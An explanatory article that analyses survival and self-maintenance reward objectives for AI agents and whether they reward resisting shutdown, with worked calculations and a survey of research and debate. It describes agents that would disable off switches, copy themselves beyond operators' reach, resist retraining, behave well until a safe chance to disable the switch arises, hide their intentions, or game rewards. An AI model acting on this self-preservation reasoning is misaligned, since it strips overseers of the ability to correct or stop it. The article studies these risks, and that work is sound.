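# Training AI agents to stay alive: survival and self-maintenance objectives and the risk that they reward resisting shutdown

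## What it means to reward an agent for staying alive

An AI agent is a program that acts, observes the result and acts again. Designers usually train agents to do a job, such as winning a game or repairing software. A survival objective instead gives an agent more reward the longer it or its copies keep running. A self-maintenance objective rewards the agent for maintaining access to what it needs to run, such as energy, storage or money. Researchers have long used such objectives with simulated robots and digital creatures, and a few now apply them to agents built on language models.

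The safety concern is that rewarding an agent for running may also reward it for avoiding shutdown, since shutdown stops it from running. Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns, particularly on how the learning rule treats the end of a run.

### Rewards, returns and horizons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (everything outside the agent), picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, which can mean giving up reward now to get more later.

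That total is the return: the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor once per step of delay. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1. If the coming rewards are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for each gram of dust it collects. It can sprint, which collects 5 grams in the first step and permanently drains the battery, or it can pace itself and collect 1 gram a step for ten steps. Sprinting has a return of 5 whatever the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, pacing has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, about 6.5, so pacing is the better policy. With γ = 0.5, pacing has a return of just under 2, so the robot should sprint. A discount factor closer to 1 gives the agent a longer horizon. A robot that could collect one point per step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ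 = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

### How an episode ends

Most training happens in episodes, after each of which the environment resets and the agent starts again. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library that gives learning programs a common interface to their environments, and distinguishes two ways an episode can stop. Termination happens when the agent reaches a certain state, such as a robot falling over or finishing its task, after which the agent collects no more reward. If an episode could have continued but reaches a time limit, it is truncated.

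Their example is a racing car that must complete a set number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the car isn't penalized for crossing the line out of control, because the episode ends before it crashes. If the finish counts as truncation, the learning rule values the last moments as though the race continued, so the car learns to drive more safely near the end, even if that makes its lap time slower.

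Many learning algorithms estimate each state's value, meaning the return to expect from there, and move that estimate towards a target after every step. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives the rule for setting the target in tasks with no natural time limit. At a true termination, the target is just the last reward, r. In every other case, including timeouts, the rule adds a single term, γ times the estimated value of the next state. Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.9 and the estimated value of the next state is 10. The target is then 1 if the programmer labelled the ending a termination, and 10 if the programmer labelled it a truncation.

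Whether training treats a time limit as truncation or as a real end can change behaviour a great deal. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, treated the time limit as truncation, and got an agent that could hop for at least a million steps. When they instead made the time limit a real end and told the agent how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward and fall at the end of the episode.

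An off switch does not fit neatly into either category, because a person decides to end the run. Pardo and colleagues advise carrying the value estimate forward whenever a run ends for a reason outside the task's own environment, and a programmer could treat an operator's interruption this way. A programmer could equally well treat it like a fall or a flat battery, and the worry about survival objectives assumes this second treatment.

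An agent trained in episodes can learn from how each one ends, because it continues into the next. An agent with one continuous life reaches its permanent end only once and can't learn from it afterwards. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the extreme case, an agent modelled as eternal, for which death does not exist. If someone stops such an agent and later restarts it, its experience simply jumps, much like that of a patient waking from a coma. To reason about a permanent end, an agent needs either a sufficient belief about it or past endings in its own history. A robot learning from scratch has neither, but a language model plausibly has the belief from the start, because its training text contains many discussions of how to switch machines off.

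### Three forms of survival objective

The simplest survival objective gives an agent a constant reward for every step it stays alive. *Fractal AI* (Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester, 2018), a treatise on planning algorithms, defines the goal "keep alive" as R = 1 in an alive state and R = 0 in a dead one. It counts an agent as alive if the agent's choices can still change what happens next. An agent is dead by this test once an operator switches it off or merely disconnects it from everything it controls. The treatise then multiplies this reward by others, such as energy or health, so that death sets the whole product to zero regardless of their values.

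When engineers add a constant reward of this kind to a task reward, they call it an alive bonus, a survival bonus or a healthy reward. It is common in simulated walking benchmarks, where Pardo and colleagues saw one agent stand still and collect it.

A designer can also create the same pressure to stay alive with a penalty. For example, an agent might receive no reward on each step and lose 1 point when it finally fails. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, failing on the tenth step lowers the return by about 0.39, while failing on the fiftieth lowers it by less than 0.01, so the best policy is again to delay failure. The pressure depends on the difference between the rewards for continuing and the rewards after stopping. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023) makes this explicit with separate reward parameters for each step alive, each step dead, the moment of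 death and each opponent killed. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that the sign of the rewards also matters. If death is worth zero, an ideal agent avoids it when all other rewards are positive and seeks it when they are all negative.

Another form is homeostatic reward, which an agent earns by keeping an internal variable near a target, or set point. The name comes from homeostasis, the biological term for keeping the body's internal conditions steady. The agent's drive, D, measures how far its internal state is from the set point. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives the reward as β(D before the step − D after it), where β is a positive constant. If a robot's set point is a battery at 80 per cent and β is 1, charging from 50 to 60 per cent cuts the drive from 30 to 20 and earns 10 points. Charging from 80 to 90 per cent raises the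 drive from 0 to 10 and loses 10 points. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point with a meal that rewards a hungry animal but penalises an overfed one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proved in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* that seeking these rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

Homeostatic reward encourages survival much less directly than a reward for each step does. Without discounting, the rewards over a whole life add up to β times the drop in drive from start to end, however long the life was. An agent that is at its target and can stay there earns zero per step, and it would also earn zero after termination. Letting the battery run down still lowers its total reward, because the drive rises as the battery drains. If the designer drops the set point and rewards the raw level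 instead, the agent gains from every extra step and every extra unit. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester give battery level as an example of such a reward, and they also discuss a bank balance, which has no obvious ceiling.

The remaining form, selection by persistence, has no reward function, and whatever lasts gets copied. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes work at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which up to tens of thousands of simple agents, each with a small neural network, live on a grid and must find food and water. The agents have no learning signal. When one reproduces, the simulation randomly mutates its offspring's network. Better foragers leave more descendants, so the population fills with agents that are good at staying alive.

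It is not always clear whether a system belongs in this category. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) present a language-model system as selection without reward. The model writes code, a sandbox of networked containers runs it, and only the attempts that gain storage space for the agent are used in the next round of training. But Dodgson and colleagues also call storage the reward signal, and they instruct the model in its system prompt to free up space for future backups. This looks more like a self-maintenance objective with a pass-or-fail test on storage gained than like natural selection.

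### Two reasons to keep running

Self-preservation in an agent can be intrinsic, meaning that continued running is itself what the agent values or what training rewards, or instrumental, meaning that the agent has to keep running to achieve some other goal. A small child who fights off sleep just to be awake is like the intrinsic case. A night watchman is like the instrumental case, because he stays awake to work his shift and goes home to bed when his relief arrives.

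*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) formalises the distinction. Its intrinsic agent maximises the discounted number of steps on which it is alive, which is equivalent to the constant reward for staying alive. Its instrumental agent maximises the discounted sum of some other reward and survives because survival helps it earn that reward. The cleaning robot that paced itself was an instrumental agent, since it looked after its battery even though it earned points only for dust.

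The two kinds of agent can behave alike, and Altman argues that watching their behaviour cannot reliably separate them. He proposes feeding records of an agent's behaviour into a small statistical model and measuring how tightly the model's hidden units depend on one another. In toy gridworlds, where he had set the agents' objectives himself, this method distinguished the two kinds every time, but it also wrongly flagged 40 per cent of one set of control agents. The method is still some way from being a practical test for deployed systems.

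Most writing on AI and shutdown concerns the instrumental case. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes the shutdown resistance already seen in current agents to goal-directed activity combined with tools and situational awareness, and rejects a survival instinct as the explanation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also treats the instrumental route as the main one, but adds that people may give an AI a self-preservation goal on purpose, some because they would be happy to see machines replace humanity, and others, with good intentions, because they want a more human-like companion. A survival objective belongs with these deliberate cases, whatever its designers' motives. It rewards the agent for continuing to run, even after its job is done. However, a neural network can earn this reward without adopting survival as a goal.

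### The question, and what could answer it

If the learner treats being switched off by a person like any other termination, a constant reward for each step alive appears to give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it earns no reward afterwards. But an agent can avoid shutdown in more than one way. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models a human observer who becomes more likely to end the episode as the costs of the agent's actions accumulate, and it describes avoiding termination and maximising reward as aligned aims. In that model, the agent lasts longer by behaving in ways the observer tolerates. Outside it, an agent might last longer by disabling the switch or leaving a copy of itself somewhere else, and a reward that counts steps alive rises by the same amount for the same extra time. Shutdown resistance means any action by an agent that prevents or delays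 shutdown by the people in charge of it, or makes that shutdown less likely. Read literally, this definition includes good behaviour, but the dangerous part is action aimed at the switch or at the people who control it.

No single kind of evidence settles whether rewarding survival leads agents to resist shutdown. Theory can show what the best policy would do under stated assumptions, but a trained network may be far from the best policy. Control benchmarks show how real learners behave when given a bonus for staying alive, but their episodes typically end when the agent falls, not when a person shuts it down. Artificial life experiments can show that selection for persistence alone produces creatures that forage and fight, but usually in worlds where no person is in charge of them. Experiments with language models can test how a system responds to an actual shutdown, but unless the model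 was trained on a survival objective, any resistance is evidence about survival as a means to other goals. Deployed agents that pay their own running costs face real consequences, but usually without the controlled comparison needed to link their behaviour to those consequences.

The evidence from language models has had the closest audit. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies across eight properties and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the 19 scored high on external validity, meaning confidence that a result would carry over from the experiment to real use, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues do not think this refutes the theoretical arguments. They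 add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically enough to score high.

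## The case for letting agents learn from survival and self-maintenance

The best-known proposal for agents that learn over a lifetime is to have them learn from the world instead of from people's judgements. It doesn't require a survival objective, and survival is only one of many signals the world could supply. A smaller group of researchers does want machines to look after themselves. Some think this would make the machines care about what they do, and others think it would help the machines cope with change.

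### Learning from a lifetime of experience

David Silver led DeepMind's work on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that text written by people can only teach an AI what people already know. They add that human raters impose a similar limit, because an agent can't discover a better strategy if the rater doesn't recognise it as better. They conclude that agents should learn mainly from their own actions, with rewards based on what those actions cause. This extends Sutton's view, from a 2019 essay, that the biggest advances come from learning with massive computing power, not from building in human knowledge (summarised in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*).

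Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proving system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proving system can check every step automatically, and most of the tasks Silver and Sutton have in mind, such as improving someone's health, have no such checker. They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

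They also want agents to live in long streams of experience. A chatbot typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. A health agent connected to wearable devices could instead follow a user's sleep and activity for months, and accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain. In reinforcement learning terms, such an agent needs a discount factor close to 1 or some other way of giving weight to distant rewards.

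The rewards in these streams should be grounded, meaning that they come from measured events in the agent's environment and not from a person's advance judgement of its action. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty. An expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging the result. Silver and Sutton list 23 kinds of signal that could serve as rewards, including hunger, profit, income, power and energy consumption.

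Silver and Sutton's list of signals doesn't include survival or running time. It does include hunger, but they never say whose. Their worked examples use heart rate, exam results, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a material, all of which measure the user or the outside world. Profit becomes a self-maintenance objective only if the agent needs it to keep running. An agent rewarded for a bakery's profit has an ordinary business goal. If the agent also had to pay for its own servers out of that profit, which Silver and Sutton don't propose, its reward would also track its ability to stay switched on.

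They cite an argument that a single grounded signal, pursued well enough, may produce broad intelligence, but they accept that an agent with one fixed signal wouldn't reliably do what its users want. They therefore sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward that a neural network computes from measured signals. At the upper level, feedback from the user adjusts the network. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the agent then raises the step count by sending the user on midnight walks, the user can complain, and the network learns to give sleep more weight. A pure survival objective instead rewards the agent for continuing to run, regardless of what the user wants.

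### What they say about safety

Silver and Sutton don't discuss shutdown, but they acknowledge that their approach will increase some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and agents that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to interpret.

They also expect three safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, and can notice when it is causing people concern or distress and change its behaviour. People can correct a bad reward gradually, for example by giving an agent told to make paperclips a new reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. Some learning requires waiting for results in the physical world, as with drug trials, and this may slow AI self-improvement. They add that none of this guarantees perfect alignment.

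The first two benefits depend on the agent letting people correct it. An agent that notices people's concern will change its behaviour only if its reward makes that worthwhile, and it could instead hide what it is doing. Proponents' example of adaptation is an agent that learns to work around malfunctioning hardware. A server that a technician has unplugged may look to the agent much like one that has failed, so the same skill could help it work around an operator.

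### One simple reward in a complex world

To argue for a single reward signal, Silver and Sutton cite *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which mentions survival by name. In the paper's example, a squirrel that seeks to minimise its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to store them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. It needs all these abilities because its world is complex, even though its reward is simple.

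The argument then extends to artificial agents. In a rich enough environment, earning even a simple reward takes a wide range of abilities. A powerful learner that keeps improving its reward will acquire whatever abilities the environment repeatedly demands, so it could become generally intelligent from one simple reward. Silver and colleagues give "battery-life or survival" as examples of such a reward for an artificial agent, and they mention survival time as an alternative to hunger for the squirrel.

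Silver and colleagues suggest that intelligence may emerge under many different rewards, and they don't claim that survival is better than the others. One of their examples is an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new technology or found a company. If such a simple reward is enough, a designer who wants a capable agent has no special reason to choose survival. The example of evolution doesn't provide a reason either, because the paper treats reproductive success as one possible reward behind natural intelligence and points out that designers can give artificial agents other goals.

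The evidence for the hypothesis comes mostly from games. AlphaZero received a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, with no intermediate rewards, and developed openings, tactics and endgame play without separate training for each. Silver and colleagues concede that such examples are far narrower than the natural world, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Glukhov (2022) rejects the hypothesis in *Reward is not enough*, arguing that reward maximisation can't explain many of the abilities Silver and colleagues list, including knowledge, perception and language.

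Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue this programme at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) presents his chapter with Sutton as the idea behind the company. According to the post, the company's first funding round reportedly raised around a billion dollars, a record for a European startup.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn through reinforcement learning, but argues that they haven't said what reward would make it safe.

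He asks what would happen if an agent maximised the rewards they suggest. An agent rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and steps could force the user to exercise forever and stop the user from turning it off. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent could take the tracker and strap it to a paint shaker. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could copy itself and gather money around the world in case the money helped it hire tutors or bribe the examiner. He thinks adding human feedback to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could force or manipulate people into giving good feedback.

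Byrnes thinks the two-level scheme fails for the same reason. He pictures the upper level setting the weight of each of a hundred measured signals. If every possible mixture leads a capable agent to behave dangerously, a clever way of choosing between mixtures doesn't help. In a follow-up post, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that reward functions are written in code, not natural language, so a programmer can't simply write "support human well-being" as the reward function.

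Developers already deal with bad rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work and be profitable for quite a while. It stops working once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prepare for it, for example by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere, because it would then be too late for developers to learn from the mistake.

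This argument is about instrumental self-preservation, and it applies to a pebble collector as much as to the exercise agent. So if Byrnes is right, not rewarding survival doesn't remove the danger. Rewarding it would still make things worse, because the agent would also have an intrinsic reason to keep running.

His conclusion assumes that these agents will become very good at planning in the real world and that their motives will come almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models are different because they inherit much of their behaviour from human text. He accepts that a reward covering only the next hour might reduce the danger, but notes that this would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

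Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. Sutton argues more broadly that machines with their own goals need not be a threat. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that at a 2023 event he called the belief that they would be catastrophic an unnecessary presumption, and compared them to people who coexist despite having different goals. In a later keynote, covered in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he argued for "decentralized cooperation" between people or machines with different aims. Byrnes answers that cooperation lasts only while both sides gain from it. He points out that European settlers could have traded with Native Americans but often gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking their property.

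Silver addresses the reward more directly in podcast remarks that Byrnes quotes. He suggests that a system whose overall goal was to support human well-being would notice people's distress and change course before it covered the world in paperclips. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains. But his suggestion assumes that the system already has the right overall goal, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write that goal.

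A commenter on Byrnes's post objected on different grounds, arguing that agents that game their rewards will produce papers and code that look good but don't work, so developers will have to solve the problem before agents can become very capable. Byrnes replied that developers could give people a reward button and tell them to press it only after checking the result, such as money in the bank. He expects this to produce capable and profitable agents until one becomes able to seize the button. The commenter doubted that people could check the work of superhuman agents this way. They disagree about how far capability can advance while the reward is still flawed.

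### Machines with something at stake

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio want machines to be designed from the start to preserve themselves. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they observe that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. A living thing has at least one goal of its own, which is to keep its body in a condition compatible with life. In animals with minds, feelings signal how well the body is meeting that goal. Man and Damasio infer that if a machine had to regulate its own condition, it might acquire something like feelings, which would give it a reason to care about what it does. They propose building such machines with soft bodies and many kinds of sensor, and expect them to function better across a range of environments.

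This argument combines a claim about engineering with a claim about feeling. A robot that monitors its own wear and temperature may well last longer in a harsh environment, and an experiment could test that. It is much harder to establish whether the robot would feel anything, but the engineering benefit doesn't depend on it. Even if both claims are true, the robot might not accept being switched off. If its goal is to keep itself in working order, its designers have to decide whether to count a shutdown by its operator as a failure.

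Christov-Moore and colleagues, who include Man and Damasio, turned the idea into an argument about safety in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising people's emotions and responding appropriately, and that a machine that did only this would resemble a sociopath, who understands other people's pain but isn't moved by it. Human empathy also involves feeling some of what another person feels, so they conclude that an empathic machine must itself be vulnerable to harm.

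The weak point is the step from being vulnerable to caring about others. Byrnes also worries about machines that behave like sociopaths, but his account of empathy suggests that vulnerability isn't enough. If you see a man queueing for ice cream, you learn what he wants and how to get ice cream yourself, but that doesn't make you want him to have any. Hunters and soldiers often understand very well what their targets want. Byrnes thinks most people care about others because they have innate social drives in addition to hunger and pain, and nobody yet knows how to write the social drives into a reward function. A robot that could suffer damage might understand injury better without minding when someone else is injured.

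The simulations in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* support this distinction. Agents that had to regulate their own internal state helped a partner when its distress directly affected that state, but not when they could only observe its condition. Vulnerability alone was not enough to make the agents help, and the experimenters had to add the connection between them.

Even with that connection, a more capable agent poses problems. If a person's distress lowers the agent's reward, the agent can help the person, but it might also be able to block the distress signal or change how the person expresses distress. The agent also still has its own needs, so when an operator wants to switch it off, its concern for the operator conflicts with its concern for itself. The argument from vulnerability doesn't establish which would be stronger.

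### A drive that outlasts the task

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) offers a more practical reason to give agents a persistent drive. An agent built on a language model currently runs inside a harness, the software that controls when it starts, tries again and stops. People write most of the harness's rules in advance, and these rules can fail when conditions change unexpectedly. A bacterium has no such rules and cannot reason, yet it keeps adjusting its behaviour as food runs out or moves. Shkolnikov therefore argues that engineers could move some of the harness's work into an adaptive component, which he calls the id, that decides which pursuits to continue, drop or change. A language model, the ego, would work out how to carry out the chosen pursuit.

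The argument holds only if a drive can develop without general reasoning or anyone specifying the desired behaviour. Shkolnikov tested this with a simulated body in a virtual Petri dish. In the versions of the dish that required sensing, the controller steering the body had only twenty parameters. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller expired, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller took over the same body. Controllers received no reward and could not observe how long they had left, so selection depended on how long they persisted.

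In the first version of the dish, a weak guidance signal already brought the body close to the food. Selection favoured controllers that pushed constantly backward, which kept the body too slow to turn and left it just inside the food zone, over controllers that used their senses to steer. A steering controller that Shkolnikov had built by hand did better, but selection never produced one like it. This casts some doubt on the claim, which some make for language models, that training on survival removes reward hacking, because the controllers lasted longer by exploiting the physics of the simulation.

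Shkolnikov then changed the dish so that the guidance signal went out of date and a constant push no longer worked well. In three runs, the selected populations spent 68, 74 and 86 per cent of their time near the food. The best constant push achieved 41 per cent and the hand-built controller 67 per cent. When he reversed the food sensor halfway through a run, populations that had stopped evolving fell below 1 per cent, while those that continued to evolve recovered to more than 41 per cent in all three runs.

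These results support the narrow premise that selection can produce and revise simple behaviour without a task reward. They don't show that the same approach would work for an agent that runs a business or repairs software. Shkolnikov had only three independent runs per condition, and he didn't connect the id to a language model. He also states that the experiment doesn't demonstrate self-preservation by an individual controller or any avoidance of shutdown; the simulation includes no attempts to switch anything off. He could fix the first dish by redesigning it, which is the kind of correction Byrnes expects a capable agent to resist.

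Shkolnikov acknowledges the risks of a larger version. The usual instrumental argument for self-preservation starts with a highly capable agent, but in his design a very simple component could make the system persist, and the language models and tools it calls on could make it capable. If such a system could copy itself, stopping one copy wouldn't stop the rest. He therefore wants to keep permissions, credentials and control over copying outside the part that adapts.

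He also warns that a system may stop obeying a safety constraint if breaking it helps the system persist. He says his experiment implies this risk but did not test it. The risk is especially high for a rule that agents must accept shutdown, because an agent that obeys the rule stops running and makes no more copies unless its operators restart it.

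## What theory says about a survival reward and the off switch

If an agent earns 1 point per step until its operator switches it off for good, a short calculation gives the value to the agent of disabling the switch.

### What the agent gains by disabling the switch

Suppose that after each step there is a probability p that the operator switches the agent off. Write V for the return the agent can expect while it is running. It earns 1 point now. With probability 1 − p it is still running on the next step, when it can again expect V, discounted by γ. So V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V, which gives

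V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

If the agent disables the switch, p becomes zero and its return rises to 1/(1 − γ). The risk of shutdown has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − p).

With p = 0.01, the agent can expect to run for 100 steps. Its returns at three discount factors are:

| Discount factor γ | Return with a working switch | Return with the switch disabled | Gain from disabling it |
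|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 1,000 | 909 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 gains little, because it gives almost no weight to rewards 100 steps away. As γ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit. A survival reward would therefore create the largest incentive to resist shutdown in the long-lived agents that Silver and Sutton want.

The number of points means little on its own, since a designer could double it by awarding 2 points a step. A more informative measure is how long the agent would go without reward to disable the switch. Suppose disabling it takes several steps, during which the agent earns nothing and the operator may still switch the agent off. At γ = 0.9, disabling the switch isn't worth even one step. At γ = 0.99 the agent should be willing to spend up to 34 steps on it, and at γ = 0.999 up to 216.

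An attempt might also be risky. Suppose it takes no time, but the operator switches the agent off immediately if it fails. At γ = 0.9 the agent should try only if its chance of success is above 92 per cent, but a 51 per cent chance is enough at γ = 0.99, and a 10 per cent chance at γ = 0.999. So the longer an agent's horizon, the less the threat of immediate shutdown deters it.

An agent might instead earn 100 points once, for a task it will finish in ten steps, and nothing else. With γ = 0.99 and the same switch, it can expect 81.8 points with the switch working and 90.4 if it disables the switch, a gain of 8.6 points. The gain shrinks as the task nears completion and is zero once the task is done. A longer horizon (γ closer to 1) makes little difference, because the gain stays below 9.6 points.

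Other tasks are less harmless. An agent that collects one pebble per step forever, at one point per pebble, has exactly the same returns as the survival agent. The two differ when the operator wants to replace them. The survival agent loses all its future reward, but the pebble agent loses nothing to an equally good replacement if its objective counts pebbles regardless of who collects them. If the survival objective also counts copies, the agent can accept shutdown as long as a copy keeps running, but this gives it a reason to put a copy somewhere the operator can't reach.

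All these figures treat p as fixed, but a real operator, like the observer modelled in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, is more likely to switch off an agent that misbehaves. Suppose good behaviour cuts p from 0.01 to 0.001. At γ = 0.99, this raises the agent's return from 50 to 91, which is most of what it could gain by disabling the switch. Disabling the switch as well would add only 9. At γ = 0.999, good behaviour raises the return from 91 to 500, but disabling the switch would add another 500. An agent could also do both, behaving well until it had a safe opportunity to disable the switch.

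### Adding a constant to every reward

An alive bonus adds a constant c to the reward on every step. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change how policies rank, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

If the agent can end the episode, the constant matters. An episode of T steps gains c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which is larger for longer episodes when c is positive. For example, suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel, which ends the episode, and nothing for waiting. It should deliver the parcel at once. If every step also earns 1 point, delivering immediately is worth 11 points, while waiting forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points at γ = 0.99, so the robot should never deliver the parcel. At γ = 0.9, waiting is worth only 10 points, so it should still deliver.

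The designer could fix this by also giving the agent 1 point per step after the delivery, forever. Delivering would then be worth 110 points and waiting 100. The same fix works in principle for an off switch, if the learning rule gives the agent as much reward after shutdown as it would have earned by running. Some designs for removing the incentive to resist shutdown build on this idea.

In a well-known example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a robot moves around a grid of eleven squares until it reaches one of two exits, worth +1 and −1. Each move has a one-in-five chance of taking it sideways. The robot also receives a fixed reward on every step, which teachers often call a living reward. Rewards are not discounted.

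With the exits' values fixed, the robot's best policy depends on the living reward. If the living reward is positive, the robot avoids both exits forever. If it is −0.01 per step, the robot heads for the good exit, but so cautiously that on the square beside the bad exit it drives into a wall until it slips sideways, away from the exit. If it is below about −1.6 per step, the robot takes the nearest exit, even when that is the bad one.

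In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter find a similar reversal for AIXI, a far more general agent. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that can learn any computable environment, but nobody can build it because it would require infinite computation. It predicts what it will observe next, and the probabilities it assigns can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no further observations.

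They prove that an agent maximising its expected return treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state with zero reward, even if its designers never assign death a value. The reversal follows because zero is the worst outcome when rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best when they are all negative.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. Such rewards would remove an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown and give it a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in its own way. For example, it might misbehave on purpose if the easiest way to end its run were to get its operator to press the off switch.

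### When another reward becomes a survival reward

An agent might behave as though survival were its reward even if its designers chose a different one. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes how this could happen to an ideal agent similar to AIXI. The agent has a "delusion box", a device that can alter its observations before they reach it. Since the reward is one of those observations, a reinforcement learning agent can set the box to report the maximum reward, 1, on every step.

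Ring and Orseau estimate that if the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. Once it does, nothing in the outside world affects its reward except things that might stop it from using the box.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the reinforcement learning agent's code. They compare this agent with a survival agent, which receives 1 on each step if its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. In one special case, the only possible change to the code turns the agent into one that always sets its own reward to zero. The two agents then behave identically, because each receives 1 on every step as long as its code is intact.

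Ring and Orseau mostly offer arguments instead of proofs. The equivalence holds for an idealized agent that already knows its environment perfectly, and it depends on the altered agent receiving less reward. Their model has no operator with a switch, although a person who deletes or rewrites the agent's program would count as part of the environment. Still, their argument shows how an ordinary reward can become something very close to a survival reward for agents able to take control of the reward signal.

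Their definition of survival requires the agent to keep its original code, which gives it a reason to resist retraining and software updates as well as shutdown. An agent that earns a point for each step it runs loses nothing from an update that leaves it running and earning. Designers who want to reward survival therefore have to decide what counts as surviving, and a strict definition makes the agent harder to correct.

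The survival agent can also become timid. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent assigns a high enough probability to being deleted, it never tries the action again, even if the deletions have stopped. An operator could use brief shutdowns in the same way to train the agent out of unwanted behaviour. But this works only because the agent's objective is to avoid shutdown, so the brief shutdowns would also give it another reason to disable the switch.

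Ring and Orseau find one kind of agent, the knowledge-seeking agent, that doesn't turn into a survival agent. The delusion box doesn't help it reach its goal, because the agent learns nothing from observations it produced itself. The agent still tries to stay intact, since it has to be running to learn, but staying intact doesn't achieve its goal without learning.

### The instrumental argument

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with almost any goal will try to preserve themselves as a means to that goal. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone specifically counteracts it. Nick Bostrom later made it part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources.

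*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this idea mathematically. It defines an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve different goals from there. For example, if each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the shutdown state gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states has more power, because it can pick the better one and get two-thirds on average.

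They then ask which actions are best for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to these states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter. In the other three-quarters, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should avoid shutdown. With a hundred such states, shutdown would be best in only one assignment in a hundred.

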